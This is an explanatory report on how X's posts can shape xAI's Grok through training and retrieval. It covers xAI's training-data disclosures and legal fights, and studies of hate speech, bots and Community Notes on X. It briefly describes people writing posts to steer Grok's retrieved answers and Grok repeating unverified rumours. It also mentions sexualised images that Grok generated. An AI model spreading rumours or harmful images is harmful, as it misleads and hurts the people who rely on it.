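# Risks of Training an AI Assistant on Its Owner's Social Platform: Grok and X

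## How does a social platform feed an assistant that its owner builds?

Grok is the name of both an AI chatbot and the large language models behind it. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how writing is likely to continue, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Grok's developer, xAI, also owns X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023. People can use Grok through its own website and apps, or on X, where the account @grok answers in public when a user tags it.

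Economists call it vertical integration when one company owns successive stages of production. Here the stages are the platform where people write posts, the model that trains on or reads those posts, and the channel that carries the model's answers back to the public. Meta is similar, since it owns Facebook and Instagram as well as the Meta AI assistant. Grok is the most complete example because reading live posts and replying among them is part of the product.

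### Who owns what

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and founded xAI in March 2023. xAI launched Grok that November, at first to a limited group of X's paying subscribers. X and xAI were then separate companies, both controlled by Musk. On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X in an all-share deal that valued X at $33 billion after debt, and on 2 February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its June 2026 share sale, treats both mergers as deals between "entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller each time. xAI has since changed its name twice, to SpaceXAI in July 2026 and to SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, but "xAI" remains the simplest label for the company across all these years.

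The current model, Grok 4.7, came out on 21 September 2026 with a larger base model than its predecessor, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that the next version, Grok 4.8, was partway through training on 10 November. On 7 December, several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing and Grok 5 had not appeared, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

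### How a post can change the model

In an invented example, a woman writes on X at 8:05 one morning, "Harbour Street bridge is closed, crews found a crack in the main span." The bridge is closed, but for a routine inspection, and there is no crack.

Her post could enter Grok during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the internal numbers that produce these predictions. Grok 4.5, from the summer of 2026, is built on a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, according to *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS.

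For each guess, the training software computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "Harbour Street bridge is closed" and the model gave "closed" a probability of 2 percent, the penalty is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. At 50 percent, it would be about 0.7. The software averages these penalties over a large batch of text, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the average, and moves on to the next batch.

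The penalty depends only on how well the model predicted the post's wording, not on whether the bridge has a crack. One post about a bridge will probably have almost no effect on the model. But patterns that thousands of posts share, such as the way people on X phrase breaking news or the accusations that tend to follow a politician's name, can affect it considerably.

Continual pre-training repeats pre-training on new text, starting from an existing model's weights. Developers use it to update a model or strengthen it in one field, which costs far less than training from scratch. What xAI calls "supplemental training" looks very similar. According to IANS, Musk said that Grok 4.5's supplemental training included data from Cursor, a coding assistant. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 then had a longer run, which used engineering data and curated model-generated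 text on reasoning and technical concepts.

Those runs were meant to improve coding and reasoning, but the method would work just as well on a month of posts from X. The bridge post would then probably affect the model more than it did in pre-training, because the dataset would be much smaller and less training would follow to dilute its effect.

A company like this can also use in-house sources other than X. Musk told investors in August 2026 that Grok 5 would train on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, 新智元 reported.

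A model that has only been pre-trained is a poor assistant. Given "Is Harbour Street bridge open?", it may well continue with a second question, because questions in its training text often follow one another. Post-training teaches it to answer instead. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

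At this stage, the bridge post could be used in an exercise where the model is given the post and a question about the bridge, and a person or an automated system scores its reply. The scorer's judgement matters more here than the quality of the post. The model learns caution if the scorer rewards "one unconfirmed post reports a closure", but it learns to pass on rumours if the scorer prefers a brisk, confident reply about a cracked span.

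Much of that judgement is automatic in Grok's case. According to SpaceXAI, xAI had the previous model, Grok 4.5, regenerate the fine-tuning examples for Grok 4.6, then used model-based checks to remove bad ones. The company lists knowledge work, coding and specialised jobs such as computer-aided design as reinforcement learning tasks. These have little to do with arguments on X, though the company does not present the list as complete. EconoTimes reported that the team revised its fine-tuning data again for Grok 4.8.

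Developers also usually use post-training to try to set an assistant's persona, the stable character, tone and attitudes it shows across conversations. Pre-training text comes from millions of people, including pedants, comedians and bigots, and a pre-trained model can write like any of them. Post-training makes one persona the default without necessarily erasing the others.

### How a post can reach an answer without changing the model

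All of this training ended before the woman wrote her post, so it doesn't help someone who asks Grok at twenty past eight whether to drive over the bridge. Retrieval can give the model newer posts like hers. Software around the model runs a search, ranks the matching posts or web pages, and adds the text of the best matches to the model's input along with the question. The model then generates its answer from everything in that input. A user can also supply a post more directly by tagging @grok underneath it and asking whether it is true.

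The bridge post can shape the answer only if the search ranks it high enough to include and the model then relies on it. Both are likely at 8:20, when there may be no other account of the closure anywhere.

The input also includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the model reads before each conversation. The instructions might be to keep replies short, or to treat claims from unknown accounts as unconfirmed. The bridge post could affect the system prompt only if it led a person to change it. An employee might see @grok repeating the story about the crack and add a line on how to handle local emergencies. Because the same text precedes every conversation in that version of the product, one edited line can change a very large number of answers the same day, without any training. An edit can also change the persona, at least on the surface, by specifying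 a blunter or more formal tone.

Suppose the woman learns of her mistake at nine o'clock and deletes the post. Once the search index updates, retrieval no longer finds the post, so new answers don't use it. If an earlier answer linked to the post, a reader could at least see the source of the claim.

If the model had already been trained on the post, deleting it from X would not change the model's weights. The weights are a huge set of numbers, and the post's effect is spread across them as tiny adjustments mixed with those from everything else, so an engineer could not look up an entry for the bridge and delete it. Models do memorise some passages word for word, especially ones that recur often, but even those are not stored in one neat place. The developer can train the model further to suppress an unwanted habit, filter its answers, or start again without the offending text, but all of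 these take more work than deleting a post.

Retrieval and training also differ in reach. A retrieved post affects only the conversations in which it appears, but it can do so within minutes of being posted and with its wording intact. What the model absorbs in training affects it everywhere it runs, including outside X, such as in Tesla cars that carry Grok. A complaint that "Grok learned this from X" can therefore describe a fault in either retrieval or training, and fixing one may not fix the other.

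The newest Grok model is not always the one that answers on X. In June 2026, while Musk's companies were testing Grok 4.5, a model about a third of its size was still running Grok on the platform, IANS reported. Results from testing the latest model through xAI's service for programmers may therefore not apply to what X users see.

### The company's case for integration

SpaceX's prospectus describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI business. As a data engine, X supplies Grok with a live stream of about 350 million posts a day. Access to the stream is proprietary, so a rival that can buy news archives or crawl the open web cannot readily get the same data. SpaceX says the stream makes Grok fresher, more relevant and more context-aware. It also argues that "grounding outputs in up-to-date knowledge and diverse viewpoints" helps Grok find the truth, which it defines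 as what is objectively true about reality, based on evidence, logic and data. It concludes that Grok can therefore give the "most objective and relevant insights".

X also distributes Grok to the public. SpaceX estimated that Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026. About 117 million of them used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million three months earlier. xAI can show a new feature to people who came to X for other reasons, while a developer without a social network has to find its audience elsewhere.

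Freshness is a good argument for using posts. On the morning a bridge closes, a local resident's post may be the only written record of the closure, though only half of what it says would be correct. A model with no information from after its last training run can't help a driver who needs to know about the closure.

The step from diverse viewpoints to objective answers is much weaker. If a thousand people repeat the story about the crack, the stream still contains only one rumour. Variety helps when the system can tell independent witnesses from people repeating a story, and the volume of posts does not give it that ability. In the same summary, SpaceX cites Grok's score on GPQA Diamond as its measure of quality, but a live feed of posts has little bearing on that test's science questions, which experts wrote and checked.

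The 350 million daily posts, as SpaceX defines them, include replies, reposts, quotes and media as well as original posts. They also include Grok's own interactions with users, and SpaceX acknowledges that AI may have written some of the posts. The supply of first-hand human observation is therefore smaller than 350 million posts a day, but the definition isn't detailed enough to calculate how much smaller.

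A prospectus is meant to sell shares, although the law punishes false statements in it, and SpaceX words much of this as what it "believes". The company had reason to make this case strongly, because it told investors that AI made up $26.5 trillion of the $28.5 trillion market it could address. Its AI segment, which includes Grok, X and the data centres, had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

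### The main worries

The trade publication Social Media Today doubted SpaceX's view that X's posts were a selling point, since some people believe that bots and political influence operations dominate the network. If hateful, careless or machine-written posts make up enough of the training text, the model may learn to imitate them. Grok also reads posts live, so it may repeat a false one before anyone has corrected it. People who know this can write posts to steer its answers. Grok's replies on X are also posts, so its mistakes may return to it through search or reach its successors through their training data. A single owner decides what X promotes, what Grok trains on and what its instructions say, and can push all three in the same direction.

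## How much of Grok's training data comes from X, and who can check?

What Grok could learn from X in training depends first on how much of its training text came from there. xAI has not published that share for any version of Grok. It has confirmed that it used X posts to pre-train Grok 4.5, its summer 2026 model. The record for earlier versions is less complete and begins with a denial.

### What xAI has said, model by model

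xAI published a model card, a short technical description, for Grok-1, which was released in November 2023. The card lists two sources of training data: the internet up to the third quarter of 2023, and material from "AI Tutors", the human reviewers who supply and curate examples. X's help page was more specific. Social Media Today, in summer 2024, and the technology news site Thurrott both quoted its statement that Grok-1 "has not been pre-trained on X data (including public X posts)".

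That denial covers pre-training but not fine-tuning, and it probably doesn't cover the many tweets copied in news stories and on other websites, which a crawl of the open web would have picked up. According to the model card, Grok-1 could not search the web on its own, and search tools supplied it with outside information. So if the first Grok sounded like X, retrieval and xAI's instructions are still likelier causes than pre-training on posts.

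X has since removed the denial from its help page. It now writes there that xAI pre-trained Grok on "a variety of data from publicly available sources" and on data that tutors curated, and that X "may share" public posts and people's conversations with Grok on X with xAI for training and fine-tuning. This wording allows xAI to train on the posts, but it isn't evidence that any particular model did. xAI (2025) was no more definite in its May FAQ, published between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4. It described the pre-training data as mainly web pages and text extracts from the internet, and mentioned public X posts only as something Grok could search.

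Firmer evidence comes from a form that EU law required xAI to fill in about Grok 4.5. The first version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, lists "social media posts" among the pre-training sources, along with scientific text, legal documents and source code, but xAI did not specify whose posts. Five weeks later, on the day Grok 4.6 came out in the EU, the company issued a second version, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which changed the phrase to "X social media posts" and added X as a source of images, audio and video.

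xAI also changed its answer about the most important websites it had crawled. In July, it listed sources such as research repositories, patent databases, government resources and community sites. In August, it added content-sharing services "like the X social media platform", the only site it named. But it wrote that the biggest domains "may comprise" this mix, so it did not confirm that X is one of them.

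xAI pre-trained Grok 4.5 on posts from X, then fine-tuned that model to make Grok 4.6, so the pre-training carries over. It is less clear whether xAI also fine-tunes on posts. X's help page allows it, but the only new source that xAI names for Grok 4.6's fine-tuning is data from Cursor, the coding assistant.

SpaceX wrote in the risk section of its prospectus that its AI product "in part utilizes data and user-generated content from the X platform", and warned that a fall in the volume or quality of posts could affect the product's development. A company has legal reasons to be careful in that section, so the dependence is probably real, although "utilizes" could refer to retrieval rather than training.

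### The other ingredients

X is one of many sources of Grok's training data. On the EU form, xAI reported using public datasets, licensed data, other private data from third parties, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data (text or media that an AI model generated). It also reported that its employees and tutors made some training data where nothing suitable existed, and that tutors used its models to produce text and audio conversations.

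The Cursor data show how much such a form can leave out. IANS reported Musk's statement that Grok 4.5's supplemental training already included data from Cursor, but xAI did not mention Cursor in the July summary. A reference to "anonymized Cursor workflow data" appeared in August, in connection with Grok 4.6.

Musk admitted in 2026 that xAI had also distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it trained on their outputs. In the two summaries, xAI lists its own models and, in August, unnamed "other models" as sources of synthetic data, but it never mentions OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, since the distillation may have served earlier versions of Grok. Because of the distillation, some of Grok's habits could come from OpenAI rather than X.

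A developer that trains on users' conversations with Grok may be training on material from X, even if it labels those conversations as user data. When someone tags @grok under a post and asks whether it is true, the resulting conversation may contain the post, the question and the reply.

### Permission by default

X quietly added a setting that let it train Grok on users' posts and turned it on for everyone, Social Media Today reported in July 2024. On 26 July, X's safety account announced that users could control whether X used their public posts to train Grok. According to Engadget's *Here's how to stop Grok's AI models using your tweets for training*, a help page with opt-out instructions had been online since at least May, but X had never made it clear that it was opting everyone in. At first, users could change the setting only on X's website, not in its phone apps.

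The opt-out switch is now under "Grok & Third-party Collaborators" in the privacy settings. A user can also keep posts out of training by protecting the account, so that only approved followers see them. X says that it and xAI may still train on an opted-out user's conversation with Grok if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on one of the answers. X also says that features such as its Grok-powered recommendations will keep learning from what the user does.

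xAI stated in both EU summaries that it does not train on X data from users who have opted out. That is a clear commitment, though outsiders have no way of testing it. Someone who opts out today can't withdraw posts from a model that xAI has already trained, and their words may survive in screenshots, news articles and other people's quotations.

X's terms apply when people use Grok on X, while Grok's own website and apps have separate terms. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 27 October, let logged-in users choose whether their conversations train the company's models. Where the law permits, people who use Grok without logging in grant the company full rights to train on what they type and receive.

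A person who signs in with an X account also agrees that the company may bring over their X post history, which appears to include posts they can view from protected accounts. If so, people who lock their accounts to keep their posts away from Grok might not expect that the company can still get those posts when a follower signs in this way. The terms do not establish that xAI trains on those posts, and X states on its help page that protected posts are not used for training.

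X has treated outside developers differently from its own. Morris (2024), in *Twitter/X will now allow third parties to train AI models*, reported that from 15 November 2024 a new privacy policy would let third-party "collaborators" train on user data. In June 2025, X banned developers from using its content or programming interface to train or fine-tune foundation or frontier models (large general-purpose models). Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train*, suggested that X wanted to protect the posts' competitive value and perhaps sell access to chosen partners.

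The ban also makes Grok harder to study. The most direct way to find out how X posts affect a model would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with recent posts and one without. Anyone who gets posts under X's developer terms would apparently need X's permission to run this experiment with a large model.

### How much text X could supply

SpaceX puts the number of daily posts at about 350 million, and the median length in an older sample of tweets was about 30 tokens. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 10.5 billion tokens a day, or about 3.8 trillion a year.

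xAI puts Grok 4.5's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens. If the true figure were only just above 10 trillion, a raw year of X would equal about 38 percent of it. This is not a plausible estimate of X's share, because SpaceX's broad definition of a daily post takes in a great deal that a developer could not use or would not want. Reposts add no new text, for instance, media may come with no words at all, and a developer may prefer to leave out Grok's replies and other AI-written posts.

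Other errors could make the estimate too low. It uses the median post length, 30 tokens, but calculating a total requires the mean. If four posts have 30 tokens each and a fifth has 500, the median is 30 but the mean is 124. X now lets paying subscribers write very long posts, so the mean today could be well above 30. xAI could also use more than one year of posts, since the platform's archive goes back to 2006.

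The uncertainty is wide, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 million of the daily posts are new text from people who have not opted out, and xAI's filters keep half of them. At 30 tokens each, the posts kept would total about 0.55 trillion tokens a year. In a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, one year of posts would make up 2.7 percent and five years nearly 14 percent.

How much of X's text the model sees depends on how the developer weights its sources, as well as on the size of the collection. Developers show the model some text several times and use only part of the rest. If X supplies *x* tokens, all other sources supply *r*, and the developer uses X's text *w* times for each pass through the others, X's share of training is *wx* / (*wx* + *r*). With the invented figures for one year, *x* is 0.55 trillion and *r* is 19.45 trillion. Four passes through X would raise its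 share to about 10 percent, and using a random quarter of the posts would cut it to 0.7 percent.

### From raw posts to training text

Developers select text before weighting it, and this selection can change the character of the text as well as the amount. The usual first step is deduplication, in which software finds identical passages, and often passages that share most of their word sequences, and keeps one copy. If 10,000 accounts paste the same slogan, it may appear only once in the training data, but most of the versions may remain if each account asks a chatbot to reword it.

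Next, a language filter estimates which language each text is in so that the developer can balance the mix. This is hard for posts because they are short and full of slang, names and links. Quality filters then apply simple rules, such as a minimum length or a limit on symbols, or use a classifier trained to recognise text similar to well-edited sources. Filters designed for web pages would discard a large part of X. A reply that reads "no it isn't" looks worthless alone but might be useful if the developer joined it to the post it answers.

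xAI could also select posts by popularity, because the public data that X may share with it includes engagement, such as how much attention a post received. Favouring popular posts would give the model more of whatever X's users engage with and its ranking system promotes. xAI has not said that it does this, and the possibility is only an inference from the data it can receive.

xAI has disclosed some of these steps in general terms. In the August summary it lists quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering for public datasets, a field it had left blank in July. It also reports keyword rules and classifiers for removing illegal content, filters that reduce personal information, and the use of a US government list of piracy sites when deciding which websites to exclude. In the 2025 FAQ it gave violent content as an example of what it removes.

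xAI has not disclosed how many X posts it started with, how many remained after filtering, what criteria its quality filters use, or how heavily it weighted the remaining posts. Anyone trying to work out X's influence on Grok would need this information. Researchers have tested how filtering affects a model, but their results are hard to apply to Grok without those details.

### California's disclosure law

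California's AB 2013 could require more detail from xAI than any other law. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train generative AI systems that they offer to Californians. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), counts 12 required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets and the number of data points in them.

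A separate count of posts from X would come much closer to revealing their share than the EU form does, but California's AB2013 does not plainly require one. It accepts ranges and estimates for datasets that keep changing, and *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that the law never specifies how detailed the summary must be. The law also has no penalties of its own, so the state's attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

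xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is an advocacy group that supports the law. In January, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports, the company asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have suspended enforcement while the case went on. It argued that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protections, taking valuable property without compensation, and that it was too vague. It also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok.

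Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret. But he found that xAI had relied on broad claims about the importance of data and had not shown that its own datasets or methods were uniquely sensitive compared with its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted disclosures, which Sokhansanj thinks weakens the argument that nobody can comply without revealing secrets. One point Sokhansanj sees in xAI's favour is that the law covers models going back to 2022, when a developer might reasonably have expected to keep such information private.

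xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The dispute there is largely about how closely judges should examine a law that compels a company to publish facts. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it. California wants a more lenient test. In its July brief, which MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) summarises, the state argued that the facts help consumers choose between AI models and called this "classic commercial speech".

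In its reply, xAI argued that competitors could use even an incomplete list of its sources to learn which data to gather. That worry is reasonable for an obscure dataset that xAI found or paid for, but much weaker for X. xAI's ownership of the platform is well known, the company had already named X's posts in its EU summary, and X's terms bar rivals from training on them. A competitor might still learn something about a good mix of sources from a precise percentage, but the law doesn't clearly require xAI to disclose one.

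Popular AI reported that the court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The duty to disclose remains in force. xAI has published a California disclosure, but it names only broad categories of data, such as public internet data and third-party material.

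Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* concludes that the ruling could put nearly any disclosure law at risk if the court applies strict scrutiny and finds a First Amendment violation. A win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws. People who had filed a brief against xAI gave a similar warning in Tech Policy Press, naming New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 among the laws that companies could challenge next.

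### The EU's form

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a standard form. xAI named X as a source on its form, but the form cannot show what percentage of the training data came from X. Developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three size bands, and the top band covers anything over 10 trillion tokens.

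In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 published entries and found six in the top band and five in the middle one. The top band included Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters. Meta and OpenAI ticked yes for all the same source categories as xAI.

Maynard also notes that the companies report these figures themselves and nobody audits them. The European Commission calls the form a "common minimal baseline" and designed it to protect trade secrets as well as to inform the public. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that entered the EU market before 2 August 2025, including Grok-1 and Grok 3. The Act lets the Commission request further documents from a developer, but the Commission would not have to make them public.

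### Privacy regulators and lawsuits

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X under the EU's privacy law because X's European company is in Dublin. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used the personal data in European users' public posts to train Grok. The commission can demand internal records and fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. It is examining whether X had a legal basis for using the posts and told people properly, so even a decision against X might not reveal how many posts xAI used.

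The commission began a separate probe in February 2026, when regulators worldwide were examining sexualised images Grok had generated. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that SpaceX cited that probe as an example in its warnings to investors.

In 2026 X petitioned the US Federal Trade Commission to end an order that the company had accepted in 2022, when it was still Twitter. The order requires X to run a privacy programme and have independent assessors check it every two years. It does not make X publish its training data, but it gives the commission a standing reason to examine how the company handles users' information.

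Private lawsuits can also force a company to hand its data records to the other side's lawyers and experts, although courts often keep such records sealed. SpaceX told investors that it was defending a case over the alleged use of copyrighted works to train its models. In August 2026, plaintiffs filed a suit alleging that xAI's training data contained illegal images.

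## What do measurements show about hate, bots and moderation on X?

xAI has not disclosed which posts it trains on, but researchers have studied the supply it can draw from. They know most about hate speech, which made up about 0.3 percent of posts on one day in 2022 and mostly stayed online. Posts containing slurs also became more common around the time Musk bought the platform. Much less is known about bots. X publishes large numbers of suspensions, but these don't reveal how many bots remain, and outsiders have found the platform harder to study since it ended cheap access to its data in 2023.

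### How moderation changed

Before Musk took over on 27 October 2022, he promised looser speech rules and a crackdown on spam bots. Most of the company's workers then resigned or lost their jobs, including many on the trust and safety team, which handled abuse (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, *X under Musk’s leadership*, 2025). In November Musk announced an amnesty for suspended accounts, and the company reinstated several influential users it had banned for promoting hate. In December it disbanded its Trust and Safety Council of outside advisers.

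Musk's slogan for hateful posts was "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", meaning that X would leave more of them up but show them to fewer people. Twitter's rules already listed reduced visibility as one of its tools before Musk bought the company (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, 2026). X set out the approach as policy in April 2023, and in the same month it deleted protections for transgender people from its policy on hateful conduct.

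X came to rely on Community Notes to address misleading posts. Twitter had started the system in 2021 as a small pilot called Birdwatch, and users worldwide began seeing its notes in December 2022.

### How Community Notes works

Volunteers write short corrections to posts, called notes, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X looks for notes that people who usually disagree with one another both find helpful, because if it only counted ratings, the larger political camp could decide which notes appeared.

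In the core version of the algorithm that X has published, the software predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as:

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The first term, *μ*, is a baseline for all ratings, and the second is higher for generous raters. The last term accounts for viewpoint. Raters don't tell the software their politics, but it gives similar values of *f*ᵤ to people who tend to like the same notes, and a note that appeals to them gets an *f*ₙ with the same sign. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for extreme values. A note generally needs an *i*ₙ of about 0.40 to appear.

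Suppose 90 raters lean one way (*f*ᵤ = 1), ten lean the other way (*f*ᵤ = −1), and the first two terms add up to 0.2 for everyone. The 90 all give a note the top rating of 1, and the ten all give it 0. Its average rating is 0.9, but the values that fit are *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0.3, so it stays hidden. A second note averages 0.8 from the larger group and 0.7 from the smaller. Its overall average is only 0.79, but its *i*ₙ is 0.55, so X shows it. (The example leaves out the penalty.)

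The same rule can hide a correct note if one camp dislikes it. Notes also take time to collect ratings, and a false post can spread in the meantime. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that community fact-checks can reduce the spread of the posts they correct, but have mixed effects on how the corrected accounts behave afterwards.

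A Community Note leaves the original post in place, so a developer who collects posts for training will still collect the false one. To train the model on both, the developer has to attach the note deliberately. xAI has not said whether it attaches notes.

### Whether hate speech rose

Hickey and colleagues measured hate speech in English from January 2022 to 9 June 2023, around the end of Musk's time as chief executive. They collected posts containing slurs from a list, sampling five random five-minute windows each day. They scored each post with Perspective, a Google service that rates text for qualities such as toxicity. Toxicity means roughly how likely a rude or disrespectful comment is to drive people out of a discussion. They kept posts that scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for toxicity and no more than 0.3 for sexually explicit content.

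When the team read 100 random posts from before filtering, 44 were clearly harmful, compared with 91 of 100 posts from after filtering.

The team also collected a baseline sample of posts containing the common words "thing", "any" or "tell", to check whether people were posting more overall. They estimated weekly totals for both kinds of post from the minutes they had observed. Hateful posts averaged 2,179 a week before the purchase and 3,246 after it, a rise of about 50 percent, while baseline posts rose by 8 percent.

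One week in April 2023 had an unusually large spike, after Bud Light featured the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney in an advertisement and a boycott followed. Without that week, the rise was still 44 percent.

Posts with racist slurs rose by 42 percent, those with homophobic slurs by about 30 percent and those with transphobic slurs by 260 percent. The last figure is the least certain because the team collected posts for only 25 minutes a day. Its estimate of 115 transphobic posts a week before the purchase is extrapolated from about two collected posts a week.

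Total weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70 percent. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the increase in likes on its baseline sample of ordinary posts. The increase is 4 percent in the introduction and 24 percent in the results section, but the weekly totals in the results section, 64.0 million and 84.6 million, imply 32 percent. All three figures are lower than the increase for hateful posts.

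Most of the extra likes came from the greater number of hateful posts. Likes per hateful post rose from 2.4 to 2.7, or 13 percent, compared with 7 percent for baseline posts. This increase still casts some doubt on whether X limited the reach of hateful posts, as its policy requires, since a post that fewer people see should usually get fewer likes. But likes are an imperfect substitute for views, because X could have shown a hateful post to a smaller, more sympathetic audience that gave it just as many likes.

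Musk claimed in December 2022 that views of hate speech were continuing to fall. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they could not test this directly. X didn't release the data behind such claims, and it may define hate speech differently than they do. For example, X treats "cisgender" as a slur.

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical research about hate on the platform. X alleged that the group had obtained data improperly and cost it advertising revenue. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech.

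### What caused the rise

Hickey and colleagues could not establish that Musk's policies caused the changes they measured, although the policies are an obvious possible cause. They compared X before and after the purchase, but did not compare it with a similar platform that had kept its owner. Other events in those months, such as the US midterm elections in November 2022, could have contributed.

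The rise began just before Musk took over, which also complicates the case. The researchers suggest that users may have expected looser rules and started early. Staff cuts and reinstated accounts could then have kept the level high, but the study cannot separate their effects from each other or from outside events.

The researchers included only English posts, which make up 31 percent of posts on X according to an estimate they cite. The trend could be different in Japanese or Spanish.

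### How much hate stays online

Tonneau and colleagues measured hate on Twitter without relying on a list of slurs. They started with all 375 million public tweets from 21 September 2022, captured ten minutes after posting, before moderators had much time to act. Trained native speakers then labelled a sample of 540,000 tweets in eight languages. Three people judged each tweet against Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct.

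On average across the eight languages, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful and 0.025 percent were violent as well. This amounts to about 225,000 hateful original tweets a day. Hickey and colleagues' slur-based method found only a few thousand a week in English. The definitions and languages differ, but the gap is so large that the slur method must have caught only a small, blatant part of the hate on X. The 50 percent rise applies to that part, and hate speech as a whole may have risen by more or less.

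Five months later, Tonneau and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still available. Users had probably deleted some of the others themselves, so the team also looked at suspensions, which only the platform can impose. Suspensions accounted for 8.6 percent of the hateful tweets.

Hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than ordinary tweets in the full language sample, a difference that could have been due to chance. Scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than ordinary tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The company was clearly able to remove unwanted material, but did so much less often for hate. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets.

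Neither the managers before the sale nor those after it can be blamed for all of this. The tweets were posted five weeks before the sale, but the check took place in February 2023, almost four months after Musk took over. An earlier study, which Tonneau and colleagues cite, found that only 3.6 percent of hateful English tweets from 2020 were gone after a month. Weak enforcement therefore seems to predate Musk's ownership.

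Most of the hateful tweets from that September day were still online in February, so a developer that waited until then to collect training data would have needed its own filters to remove them.

### Bots and coordinated accounts

Inauthentic accounts misrepresent who runs them. Some are bots, which post automatically, but people can also run networks of fake accounts by hand. Since researchers rarely know who runs an account, they look for suspicious behaviour.

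Hickey and colleagues looked for three signs of coordination between accounts: posting the same hashtags in the same order, reposting unusually similar sets of posts, and being active at nearly the same times. Each method flagged roughly 4,000 of the 3.1 million accounts in the sample. The largest networks included accounts posting about the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region and others promoting World Cup betting. The flagged accounts showed no significant change in posting after the purchase.

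That result does not support Musk's promise to defeat the bots, but it's weaker than it may look. The comparison used accounts that had posted both before and after the purchase, so it would miss bots that X had removed and new ones that replaced them. The methods also make mistakes, and one of them flagged the National Basketball Association's official account.

The team also ran accounts through Botometer, a tool that scores how bot-like an account is. Scores were higher in a random sample of 100 accounts from after the purchase than in 100 from before it. The difference was not significant when the researchers picked accounts by drawing random posts, which favours accounts that post often. The number of bots may therefore have grown without their share of posts growing. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies and stocks, which often contain spam, rose clearly after the purchase.

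Some activity that looks automated does not come from bots. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025), a study of Indian misinformation on X, examined 5,493 accounts that had posted identical copies of false claims. Fewer than 1 percent behaved like bots, so removing every bot would have left most of these accounts in place.

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where an account appears to operate. Chuai and colleagues used this feature to study 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. By design, X's information contradicted that claim for half of the accounts, so the study does not measure how common false locations are.

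Before the feature appeared, the mismatched accounts had posted more misleading, scam-related and cryptocurrency content than the others, but less toxic content. They had no distinctive political leaning. A toxicity filter would therefore be a poor way to keep such accounts out of training data. Some of the accounts may have been honest, since people move abroad without updating their profiles.

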